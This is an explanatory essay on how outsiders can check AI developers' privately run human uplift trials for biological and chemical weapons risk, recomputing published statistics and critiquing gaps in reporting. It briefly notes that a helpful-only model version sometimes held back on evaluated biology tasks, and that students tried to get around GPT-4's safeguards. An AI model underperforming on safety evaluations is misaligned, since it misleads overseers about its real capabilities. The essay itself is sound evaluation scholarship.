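# How outsiders can judge human uplift studies run privately by AI developers

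## What a human uplift study is and how a developer uses one

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with using only the tools they would otherwise have. AI developers run such studies on dangerous tasks, most often in biology, to learn whether a new model could help someone cause mass harm. They usually run them in private and publish a short account in the model's system card, a report released with the model that covers its safety tests.

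In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released generally. The company had to judge whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Part of its evidence was a trial in which biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus, some with the model and some with only the internet. In a description of less than two pages, Anthropic gave the number of participants, the hours they had and the average number of serious errors, but not the grading rubric, the participants' instructions or the protocols they wrote. Based on this trial and other tests, the company added real-time filters for dangerous content and controls on who could be exempted from them. The public has only that short description for judging whether the trial supports those safeguards.

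People who run such studies have the same trouble with each other's work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and one complained that developers' reports omit even basic details: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's trials because for some time there were few others. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for Anthropic and "None" for the other six.

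Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because it suggests improvement, though a study can also find that access to a model makes no difference or makes people perform worse. Companies also use the term loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved.

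Some exercises with human participants are not uplift studies. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and compared teams that included specialists with teams of generalists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not test this.

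### The steps of a study

Researchers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and by what route. They cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a task to stand in for that route. In the Mythos Preview trial, the stand-in was a written protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Anthropic considered it representative of the specialized knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. Any such task covers one route among many, and one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on the tested route does not rule out uplift on the others.

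Developers then recruit students, professionals or scientists to stand in for real attackers, who do not sign up for trials. These participants have different motives and different things to lose. Anthropic used biologists with PhD-level training and no background in weapons or biodefense. It was worried about the model helping people who might have only an undergraduate science degree, so the participants probably knew more than the people they represented. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the measured uplift, because a trained biologist may have less to gain from the model but may also be better at catching its mistakes.

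Next, the researchers divide the participants into groups, ideally at random. Random assignment evens out prior skill and motivation on average, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI. The control group works without the model, usually with only the internet. The other group has the internet and the model, often in a helpful-only version with its trained refusals removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In the Mythos Preview trial, 12 people had the new model, 10 had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 6 had only the internet. Anthropic did not explain how it assigned people to these groups.

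Keeping the control group away from AI is hard because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. In a drug trial, patients who do not receive the drug can seldom get it elsewhere. One of the interviewed experts therefore expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials.

Everyone gets the same working time, which in this trial was 16 hours spread over three days. An earlier trial with the model Claude Opus 4.5 allowed four days, and Anthropic noted that such differences in conditions might explain some of the gap between the two trials' results.

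Graders with subject knowledge then mark the work against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. Anthropic's rubric had 96 points and 18 places where a participant could commit a critical failure, an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Graders can work without knowing which group a protocol came from, but participants know whether they have a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues point out that their expectations of it can affect how they perform.

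Finally, the researchers compare the groups with each other and with a benchmark. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, against 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The Mythos Preview group's average was well above Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result, which was an average below 1.8 critical failures.

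That benchmark depends only on how well the assisted group did. If the control group, which had only the internet, had done just as well, the result would have been the same, even though the model would have contributed nothing. Other trials set their benchmark on the gap between the groups, so how they express the gap matters a good deal.

### Difference, ratio and uncertainty

A developer can measure uplift either by subtracting the control group's average score from the assisted group's or by calculating the uplift ratio, which is the assisted group's average divided by the control group's.

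In one invented trial, the control group averages 10% on the rubric and the group with AI averages 30%. In another, the averages are 60% and 80%. The difference is 20 percentage points in both trials, but the ratio is 3 in the first and about 1.3 in the second. A company that had set its threshold at a ratio of 2 would flag the first model but not the second. No model could reach that threshold in the second trial, because even a perfect score of 100% would give a ratio of only about 1.67. An easier rubric or a more skilled control group can therefore lower the ratio without any change in the model.

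A ratio of 3 means that one group's average rubric score was three times the other's, not that its members were three times as likely to succeed. A plan that scores three times as high may still contain an error that makes it fail. Readers need both group averages, from which they can calculate the ratio or the difference.

Averages from small groups are also imprecise. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. Dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically fall from its true value if researchers repeated the trial with new people of the same kind. With nine people and a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12 ÷ 3, or 4 points.

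A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated trials. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average for large groups, and somewhat more for very small ones. If the nine people averaged 30%, it would run from about 21% to 39%. When a report gives an average with an unlabeled plus-or-minus figure, the reader cannot tell whether the figure is the standard deviation, which describes the spread among people, or the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the average. With nine people, the standard deviation is three times the standard error.

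Uncertainty in the control group's average affects the ratio most when that group scores low. Suppose the true control average in the low-scoring trial was one standard error away from the 10% observed, at 6% or 14%. With the assisted group still at 30%, the ratio becomes 5 or about 2.1. The same shift in the high-scoring trial gives a ratio of about 1.4 or 1.25. In both trials, the difference between the groups becomes 24 or 16 points.

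When Anthropic says one group did "significantly" better than another, it presumably means the difference was statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the model had no effect. The usual cutoff is 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 0.5% for new causal claims. It also recommends reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, which is sensible because statistical significance alone doesn't show how large the effect was.

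### From a trial result to a safeguard

Some developers publish a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Under Anthropic's September 2026 wording, a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of these kinds.

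A trial is only part of the evidence on whether a model has crossed such a line. In the process Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, its specialists write up the results of uplift trials, automated tests, outside assessments and red teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. Colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. The system card then explains what the new model changes, while a separate risk report, published less often, covers all the company's models and safeguards.

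Developers have a lot of room for judgment in how they act on a study's results. Mythos Preview did not meet the benchmark in its virology trial, but Anthropic still applied the safeguards that go with CB-1 because it was hard to be confident either way. A year earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections for a similar reason, after a trial and other tests left it unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in use. This caution is reassuring, but it also means that outsiders cannot infer the strength of the evidence from the safeguards a developer applies.

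The link is no clearer for the higher threshold, CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card's conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2, but asked what result would have triggered it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also accepted the company's conclusion on the public evidence, but objected that that conclusion relied heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts.

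Developers also use question-and-answer tests, which need less judgment because a computer can mark them, and which are cheap and easy to repeat on every new model. But most of these tests are now too easy, and another high score adds little once every new model beats the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* showed models rapidly approaching perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests in this field. On a harder test of practical virology, experts averaged 22%, and Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview.

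A high score also does not show whether a person could use the knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argued that a quiz is not enough, and that the proper comparison is between people with the model and people with the internet, the most accessible alternative. Human uplift trials make this kind of comparison, which is why they matter as evidence. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished tests that show a model is safely below a threshold from tests that show it has crossed one, and wrote that the second kind typically involve human uplift trials.

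Each uplift trial needs new participants, so a developer cannot simply rerun one when a new model appears. Anthropic now says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The decision about a model's risk can then depend heavily on comparison with an earlier model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, noting that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

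### Three separate questions

Someone who reads a trial result in a system card can doubt it in three quite different ways.

A published average doesn't show whether a study was done as described. Participants in the control group may have secretly used a chatbot, graders may have known whose work they were marking, or the company may have chosen its benchmark after seeing the scores. To check, outsiders need records made at the time, such as usage logs and a dated plan, or an observer who was there.

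Outsiders can partly check whether a study's result follows from its data, for example by dividing one published average by another to see whether the stated ratio is right. But they need the individual scores to check a confidence interval properly, or to find out whether one brilliant participant produced most of the effect.

A company can run a trial honestly and calculate everything correctly, and the result may still reveal little about what an attacker could do. Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol in the Mythos Preview trial would leave a large gap between writing the procedure down and carrying it out. Wet-lab studies, in which participants do physical laboratory work, come closer to testing whether people can carry out a procedure. Anthropic ran a pilot of this kind in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. Its 2025 article reported no sign of uplift, but the internet-only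 group also did surprisingly well. The pilot therefore could not show much about the model, though it gave some reason to doubt that hands-on skill is as great a barrier as many people suppose.

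## What developers' reports disclose about their biology and chemistry trials

To check a trial, an outsider would want to know who took part and how the company recruited them, what the control group could use, how long everyone worked, which version of the model the trial tested, and who graded the work and by what rubric. To check the result, the outsider would also need the spread of the scores, the statistical test and each participant's data. Anthropic's reports include some of this information, but what they include varies from one release to the next.

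The table covers nine trials that Anthropic described between May 2025 and June 2026. Its entries come from the text of each account. Several accounts also include charts, from which readers could estimate some of the missing scores.

| Trial and date of publication | Participants | Control group | Time | Graders | Results in the text | Spread or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapon acquisition plan (May 2025) | Groups of 8–10 from two recruitment firms | Internet only | Up to 2 days | Deloitte | Both averages and the ratio | Unlabeled ± figures |
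| Wet-lab pilot (September 2025, run in 2024) | 8, split unknown | Internet only | No information | No information | "No uplift," without scores | None |
| Opus 4.5, virology protocol (November 2025) | PhD-level experts, no number until April 2026 | Internet only | 4 days | No names; Deloitte designed the rubric | Ratio and assisted group's average | None |
| Opus 4.6, virology protocol (February 2026) | PhD-level experts, no number until April 2026 | Yes, no size | 3 days | No names; Deloitte designed the rubric | Assisted group's average only | "Significantly fewer" failures, no test named |
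| Opus 4.6, creative biology (February 2026) | 20 molecular biologists, split unknown | Internet only | Up to 20 hours over 3 days | Several experts, some from government | Ratio of about 2 | No test named |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol (April 2026) | 12 with the model, 10 with Opus 4.6 | 6, internet only | 16 hours over 3 days | No names | Assisted groups' critical failures | "Significantly better," no test named |
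| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario (April 2026) | 10 biologists | No mention | Up to 16 hours | Several outside experts | No scores | None |
| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario (June 2026) | 5 teams of 3 | No mention | No information | Outside experts | No scores | None |
| Mythos 5, chemistry (June 2026) | 7 chemists with the model | 3, internet only | No information | Outside experts | No scores | "Significant uplift," no test named |

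Anthropic did not publish the participants' instructions, finished work or individual scores for any of the nine trials. It said where it found participants only for the Opus 4 trial, naming the firms SepalAI and Mercor. For the other trials, it gave at most the participants' qualifications, such as a PhD in biology, and did not explain how it chose among qualified people.

Anthropic also kept the virology rubric private, apart from the number of points and possible critical failures. But it published in full, in the Mythos Preview card, a simpler scale that experts used in red teaming. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could offer. It contains no biology, so publishing it revealed no sensitive information.

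### From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

In its report on Opus 4, the oldest of these accounts, Anthropic gave the average scores of both the assisted group and the control group, which it did not do in the text for any later trial in the table. It also reported that participants could use any software but got no advice on how to use it, and that a group with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, used an early version that was probably weaker than the released one. Deloitte, the consulting firm that graded the plans, had updated its rubric since the previous model's trial, so Anthropic gave that model's uplift ratio under the new rubric to allow comparison.

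The Opus 4.5 trial, six months later, used a different task and participants. PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that either an uplift ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group would be an important signal. It reported a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures.

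With a ratio that close to the threshold, a reader would want the control group's average, the number of participants and the spread of their scores, but the text includes none of these. Five months later, Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview card that the groups had ten people with the model and eleven without it. In groups that small, one unusually strong or weak participant could have moved the ratio past 2.

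Anthropic wrote that it had "pre-registered" the two criteria. Preregistration normally means recording a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis publicly before anyone sees the data. The account of the trial has no link to such a record and no date for one, so outsiders cannot confirm when Anthropic chose its criteria.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its criteria. In the new virology trial, with Claude Opus 4.6, the assisted group would have to average fewer than 1.8 critical failures to meet the threshold. Anthropic said that, after consulting experts, it thought this better represented the difficulty of carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world. It did not mention the earlier ratio-based criterion or give a ratio for the new trial.

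The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures. It mattered two months later, because the Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 would have met the old criterion. Anthropic did not change the criterion in response to that result, since it published the new one in early February and dates the first internal release of Mythos Preview to February 24. The stricter criterion is also defensible, because a protocol with four critical failures does not work. But the account of the Mythos Preview trial does not mention that the same result would have counted as an important signal under the criteria used for Opus 4.5.

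The February card also has different figures for the earlier trial. In November, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 users averaged 0.668 of the available points and 5.8 critical failures. In February, it gave 0.61 and 5.6, while the figures for Opus 4 stayed the same apart from rounding. In its account of the trial, Anthropic did not explain the change. Deloitte may have regraded the protocols or revised the rubric, or Anthropic may have changed which participants it counted. Anyone with the individual scores could probably find the reason quickly.

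The February card also covers a trial of creative biology, in which 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology wrote reports on new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic set a criterion in advance that required a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. It reported that the group with the model scored about twice as high, and that experts did not broadly judge any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. It did not say whether the difference in scores was statistically significant, so readers cannot tell whether the trial met the first part of the criterion.

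Anthropic reported that users of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly in this trial. It isn't clear whether the Opus 4.5 users were among the 20. If they were, each of the three groups had about seven people, and a test on groups that small would detect only a large difference between the models.

Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview virology trial is the most detailed on design. Anthropic gave the size of every group, outlined the rubric, and added five runs in which the model did the task without a human. The protocols from those runs had three to five critical failures each and scored at least as well as the typical protocol from a person using the model.

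The text still omits the most important number, the average for the internet-only control group. Anthropic gave figures comparing the Mythos Preview group with users of older models, but compared it with the control group only in words. The Opus 4.6 users' average of 6.6 critical failures is the same as in the February card, which suggests that Anthropic reused that group's results. It did not say whether the six people in the control group also came from the earlier trial. If they did, nobody randomly assigned participants to Mythos Preview or the internet alone, and the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

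### The two Mythos 5 trials

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model near the border of CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Good evidence from human trials would therefore have been especially valuable, yet Anthropic described the results of both its trials almost entirely in words.

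In the first trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. According to Anthropic, the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic called this an uplift trial but mentioned no team that worked without the model. Three skilled people with a search engine might have produced a similar plan, and readers can't rule that out from the published account. Outside experts graded the plans, but Anthropic did not publish their scores. The reported uplift is therefore the teams' own opinion, and people are not always good judges of how much a model has helped them. In the red teaming of Mythos Preview, several experts had concluded that the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. According to Anthropic, one of them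 warned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to notice errors outside one's own field.

The similar trial for Mythos Preview had the same weakness, but Anthropic at least gave a time limit and a benchmark for it, and gave neither for Mythos 5. By that benchmark, the result would have been notable if graders had judged one plan both substantially uplifted and credibly executable, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models.

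The second trial did have a control group. Ten chemists with PhDs worked independently on a task about novel chemical agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic wrote that uplift "clustered at moderate" and that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group. It did not report averages, a range or how long the chemists worked, and it did not define "moderate," which is not the name of any level on the 0-to-4 scale in the Mythos Preview card.

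"Significant" may have meant "large." If Anthropic meant it statistically, that is hard to achieve with a control group of three. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard test for small groups, uses only the ranking of the scores. Comparing each of the seven chemists who had the model with each of the three who did not gives 21 pairs. To reach the usual 5% cutoff, counting differences in either direction, the chemists with the model would have had to score higher in at least 20 pairs, so one control participant outscoring two of them would have ruled it out. The model may well have helped that much, but nobody outside the company can check without the ten scores.

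Anthropic published more figures for a tabletop exercise on plant disease, which had no control group, than for either trial. It also described Mythos 5's failures at length. Chemists had to check its arithmetic by hand, its estimates changed when they asked again, and its first plans were too optimistic. These observations help readers understand the model's weaknesses, but they do not show how much better people performed with it.

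Anthropic's evidence that the version it tested was as capable as the released model also became weaker. It usually tests an early helpful-only version because the trials take too long to wait for the final model. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it compared the two versions on automated tests and found them about equally capable. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not compared them directly but expected them to be broadly similar. It also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes tended to refuse or hold back on a few biology tasks that could have harmful uses, though it did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. If the helpful-only version was weaker than the released model, the trials understated what the released model could do.

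### Later models and missing trials

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes no human trial. Anthropic tested the model's biological abilities with automated tasks, on which it did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in biology.

Part of the reason was a small experiment in which each model planned a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. Opus 5 completed neither of its two runs because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic acknowledged it had not done such experiments at scale. Three runs are weak evidence, although the failures were large and the company described them in more detail than the results of the Mythos 5 human trials.

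Skipping a trial is reasonable when a similar model already has good human evidence behind it. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, so a reader who wants to know what people could do with Opus 5 has to rely on trials described without scores. Anthropic's next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, did not provide the missing evidence because its exercise with biologists had no group working without the model. Anthropic then compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1.

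### The wet-lab pilot

The 2024 wet-lab pilot is the only trial in the table that did not produce a document. The public knows about it mainly from one paragraph in Anthropic's September 2025 article, which does not state the version of Claude, the tasks, the time allowed, the participants' experience or the method for measuring success.

The report also leaves out how many of the eight participants had access to Claude. Even with an equal split, all four people with the model would have had to outscore all four without it to reach the 5% cutoff on the Mann–Whitney test. Because the internet-only group did so well, the model had little room to improve scores.

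The pilot's tentative lesson about hands-on skill depends on whether the eight people had worked in a laboratory before. If they had, their success would be weak evidence of what novices can do. In the same article, Anthropic announced that it would co-sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention.

### Other developers

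In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no trial for six developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published a study with human participants in 2024, however, so the listing does not mean that none of the six had ever run a trial. Others may have run trials and kept them private.

The Institute's comparison also counts trials without rating whether an outsider could check the results. Its entry for Anthropic, for example, repeats the design from the system card, including the group sizes, the two-day limit and Deloitte's role as grader, but gives no such rating. The comparison is out of date, because Anthropic published eight of the nine trials in the table after the Institute made its list.

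Epoch AI surveyed eight developers' biology tests in June 2025 and concluded that readers largely have to take the results on trust. This is a bigger problem for human trials than for public question-and-answer tests, which anyone with access to the model can rerun. Nobody outside the company can rerun a trial when its instructions and rubric are private.

Anthropic also publishes much longer system cards than some of its competitors. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But length is a poor guide to whether a trial can be checked. The Mythos 5 card has more than 300 pages but gives the results of its two human trials in a few sentences.

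Anthropic attracts most of the criticism of these trials because it has published the most about them. Readers can object to a control group of three, or to an unexplained change in an average, only because the company published the group's size and both versions of the average. A developer that runs no trial, or runs one and doesn't report it, avoids this criticism, so critics who only count flaws give companies a reason to publish less.

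It would be fairer to compare companies first on whether they have reported a trial at all, and only then on how good the report is. Anthropic would do well on the first measure. Some of the gaps in its reports look easy to fill. In May 2025 it published a control group's average score for a trial about acquiring a biological weapon, so it could probably do the same for its later trials.

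## What can be recomputed from the published numbers

A reader with a calculator can check a good deal of a published trial, depending on which numbers the company released. OpenAI's early study of GPT-4 is a good first example because the company released far more than developers usually do.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly chose half of the biologists and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest used the internet alone, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The biologists given GPT-4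 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students given it had the ordinary version.

An outside specialist marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the marks. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on average, and students 0.25 points higher. The gains for completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. There was no clear effect on innovation, time taken or difficulty. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

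The students may have gained less than the experts because they had less expertise or because their version of the model refused more often. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed that students spent time trying to get around the model's safeguards.

Whether the experts' gain was statistically significant depended on how OpenAI adjusted for the number of tests it ran. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 tests. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests with a 5% cutoff would produce two or three "significant" results by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, the cutoff fell from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference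 in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It presumably meant the experts' difference, but didn't say so.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the Bonferroni correction soon after the study appeared. He argued that it is meant for studies in which researchers test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one works. OpenAI's main question was obvious from the start, he said, and a single test could have answered whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was innocent but led OpenAI to underreport the risk. He also pointed out that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect, especially with 25 people in a group.

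I'd-rather-be-safe reasoning of this kind also appears in the study itself.

OpenAI wrote that standard methods aim to avoid false alarms, but that missing an effect could be far worse than a false alarm in a test meant to give early warning of danger.

Some correction may still be justified, because OpenAI ran dozens of tests and its account doesn't name total accuracy as the main outcome in advance. Picking that outcome after seeing the results allows some of the selective choice that the correction is meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise would be to test each of the five measures once for experts and once for students, which makes ten tests and a cutoff of 0.5%. OpenAI published its raw data, so a critic can run this version too.

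Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on one task, against one of the 25 without it, and wrote that on one interpretation experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed. But only five experts scored that high. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of the five would have been in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time. He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have led on most of the tasks anyway.

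Marcus called for a larger, preregistered follow-up with a single test, which would have settled the matter better than any reanalysis. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the dispute over the correction and also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

This argument was possible only because OpenAI published the group sizes, the tests, the number of high scorers and the awkward footnote. It withheld the list of tasks and the full rubric because they might help an attacker, but critics didn't need them to examine the statistics.

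### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic published less about its May 2025 trial of weapon acquisition plans with Claude Opus 4, but enough for readers to calculate a rough confidence interval. Average rubric scores were 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic gave uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

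The published ratios are consistent with the averages. Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, and dividing 42 by 25 gives 1.68, so rounding explains the small differences from the published ratios.

A confidence interval for a ratio takes more work, because both averages are uncertain. The usual approximation is:

exp(ln R ± 1.96 · √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²))

Here R is the ratio, m₁ and s₁ are the assisted group's average and standard error, and m₀ and s₀ are the control group's. The formula uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes its uncertainty lopsided.

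Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, and each group had nine people (the middle of the reported range of 8 to 10), the standard error in both groups is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.33 points. That is about 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the assisted group's. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two proportions is 0.186. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.366, and the exponential of 0.366 is 1.44. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of the two averages, 2.52, by 1.44 gives the ends of an approximate 95% confidence interval, about 1.75 and 3.6.

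The ± figures could also be standard errors or 95% margins (half the width of a 95% confidence interval). The table shows the calculation for all three meanings.

| Meaning of ± | Implied standard deviation in the control group | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 13 points | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin | 20 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
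| Standard error | 39 points | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These intervals are approximate, and a method designed for very small groups would make them slightly wider.

The standard-error reading is hard to believe because it implies that the nine internet-only participants' scores, which averaged 25%, had a standard deviation of 39 points. Since scores could only range from 0% to 100%, a few would have to be very high and almost all the others close to zero. Anthropic reported that every participant in the trial made critical failures, which makes such high scores unlikely.

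On either of the other readings, Opus 4 clearly helped, because the whole interval lies above 1, the ratio that would mean no uplift. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both intervals exclude 5 but include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the ratio was below 2.8 under either reading.

The missing label matters more for Sonnet 4. If ± is a standard deviation, the interval ends at 2.5 and the model is below the threshold. If it is a 95% margin, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.0, so the trial can neither rule out a ratio above 2.8 nor show that the model helped at all. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for stronger safeguards. It had other evidence, including expert red teaming, but labeling the ± would have let readers judge how much the trial contributed.

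### Thresholds that a trial cannot reach

The higher threshold, a ratio of 5, may have been impossible to reach in this trial. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI's survey of developers' tests, that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, even a group with perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 4. Ho and Berg allowed that the scale might go higher, since Anthropic didn't give its range.

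Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but it didn't define the term. The natural meaning is the difference between the two groups' average scores, which would require the assisted group to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested dividing that difference by the assisted group's average. A raw uplift of 0.8 is then the same as a ratio of 5, which would also require a score above 100%. Under either definition, the assisted group could have reached the threshold only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

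Anthropic probably took these numbers from its analysis of real attacks. It wrote that written plans are a much weaker proxy for the real world, but that, to be conservative, it had adopted a similar threshold for the trial. A model can easily multiply an attacker's 1% chance of success by five, but a rubric score that starts at 25% can at most quadruple. The upper threshold was therefore less conservative than it sounds.

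To reach the lower threshold, a ratio of 2.8, the assisted group would have needed to average 70%, 7 points more than it did. The ratio would also have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. That 2.5-point difference is smaller than the control group's standard error, however the ± figures are interpreted, so a different handful of people with only the internet could easily have put Opus 4 over the threshold.

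Anthropic seems to have understood how little the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 meant. It called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied them. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, despite their doubts about what the tests measured. A company that treated 2.8 as a strict cutoff could have cited the same trial as a reason not to apply those safeguards.

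### Recovering a missing control average

A reader can sometimes work out a number that a company left out. For the virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's text gives the assisted group's average score (0.668) and the uplift ratio (1.97), but not the control group's average. Dividing the score by the ratio gives a control average of about 0.34.

The same calculation for Opus 4, which scored 0.498 with a ratio of 1.82 on this task, gives a control average of about 0.27. This fits Anthropic's remark that the control group scored higher in the Opus 4.5 trial, which it attributed to a time limit of four days instead of two. The extra time therefore made a high ratio harder to reach. Against the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of about 2.4, but that comparison would be unfair because its users also had the extra days.

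The criterion was a ratio above 2. With the control group at 0.34, the assisted group missed it by about one percentage point.

In February 2026, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.5 group's average to 0.61 but gave no new ratio, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio fell to about 1.8, well below the criterion. If Anthropic or Deloitte also revised the control scores, the ratio could have risen or fallen.

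### The Mythos Preview virology trial

The published account of the Mythos Preview trial doesn't give average rubric scores in its text, so a reader can't calculate a ratio. But a reader can still make some checks using the counts of critical failures. People with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, while Anthropic's threshold was 1.8.

The group's best protocol had two critical failures, so the average would still have been two if all 12 people had matched it. Bad luck in recruiting could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

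The average number of failures gives a rough probability that a user writes a workable protocol, meaning one with none of the 18 possible failures. If each failure is equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 1.8 means a 10% chance of each, and the probability of avoiding all 18 is 0.9^18, or about 15%. At an average of 4.3, the probability is about 0.7%, and at 4.5, the bar Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, it is about 0.6%. Real failures are neither equally likely nor independent, because some steps are harder than others and some people are better at all of them. The figures still suggest that a model could meet the old bar of 4.5 when its users almost never wrote a workable protocol, but would meet the new bar of 1.8 only when perhaps one in seven did.

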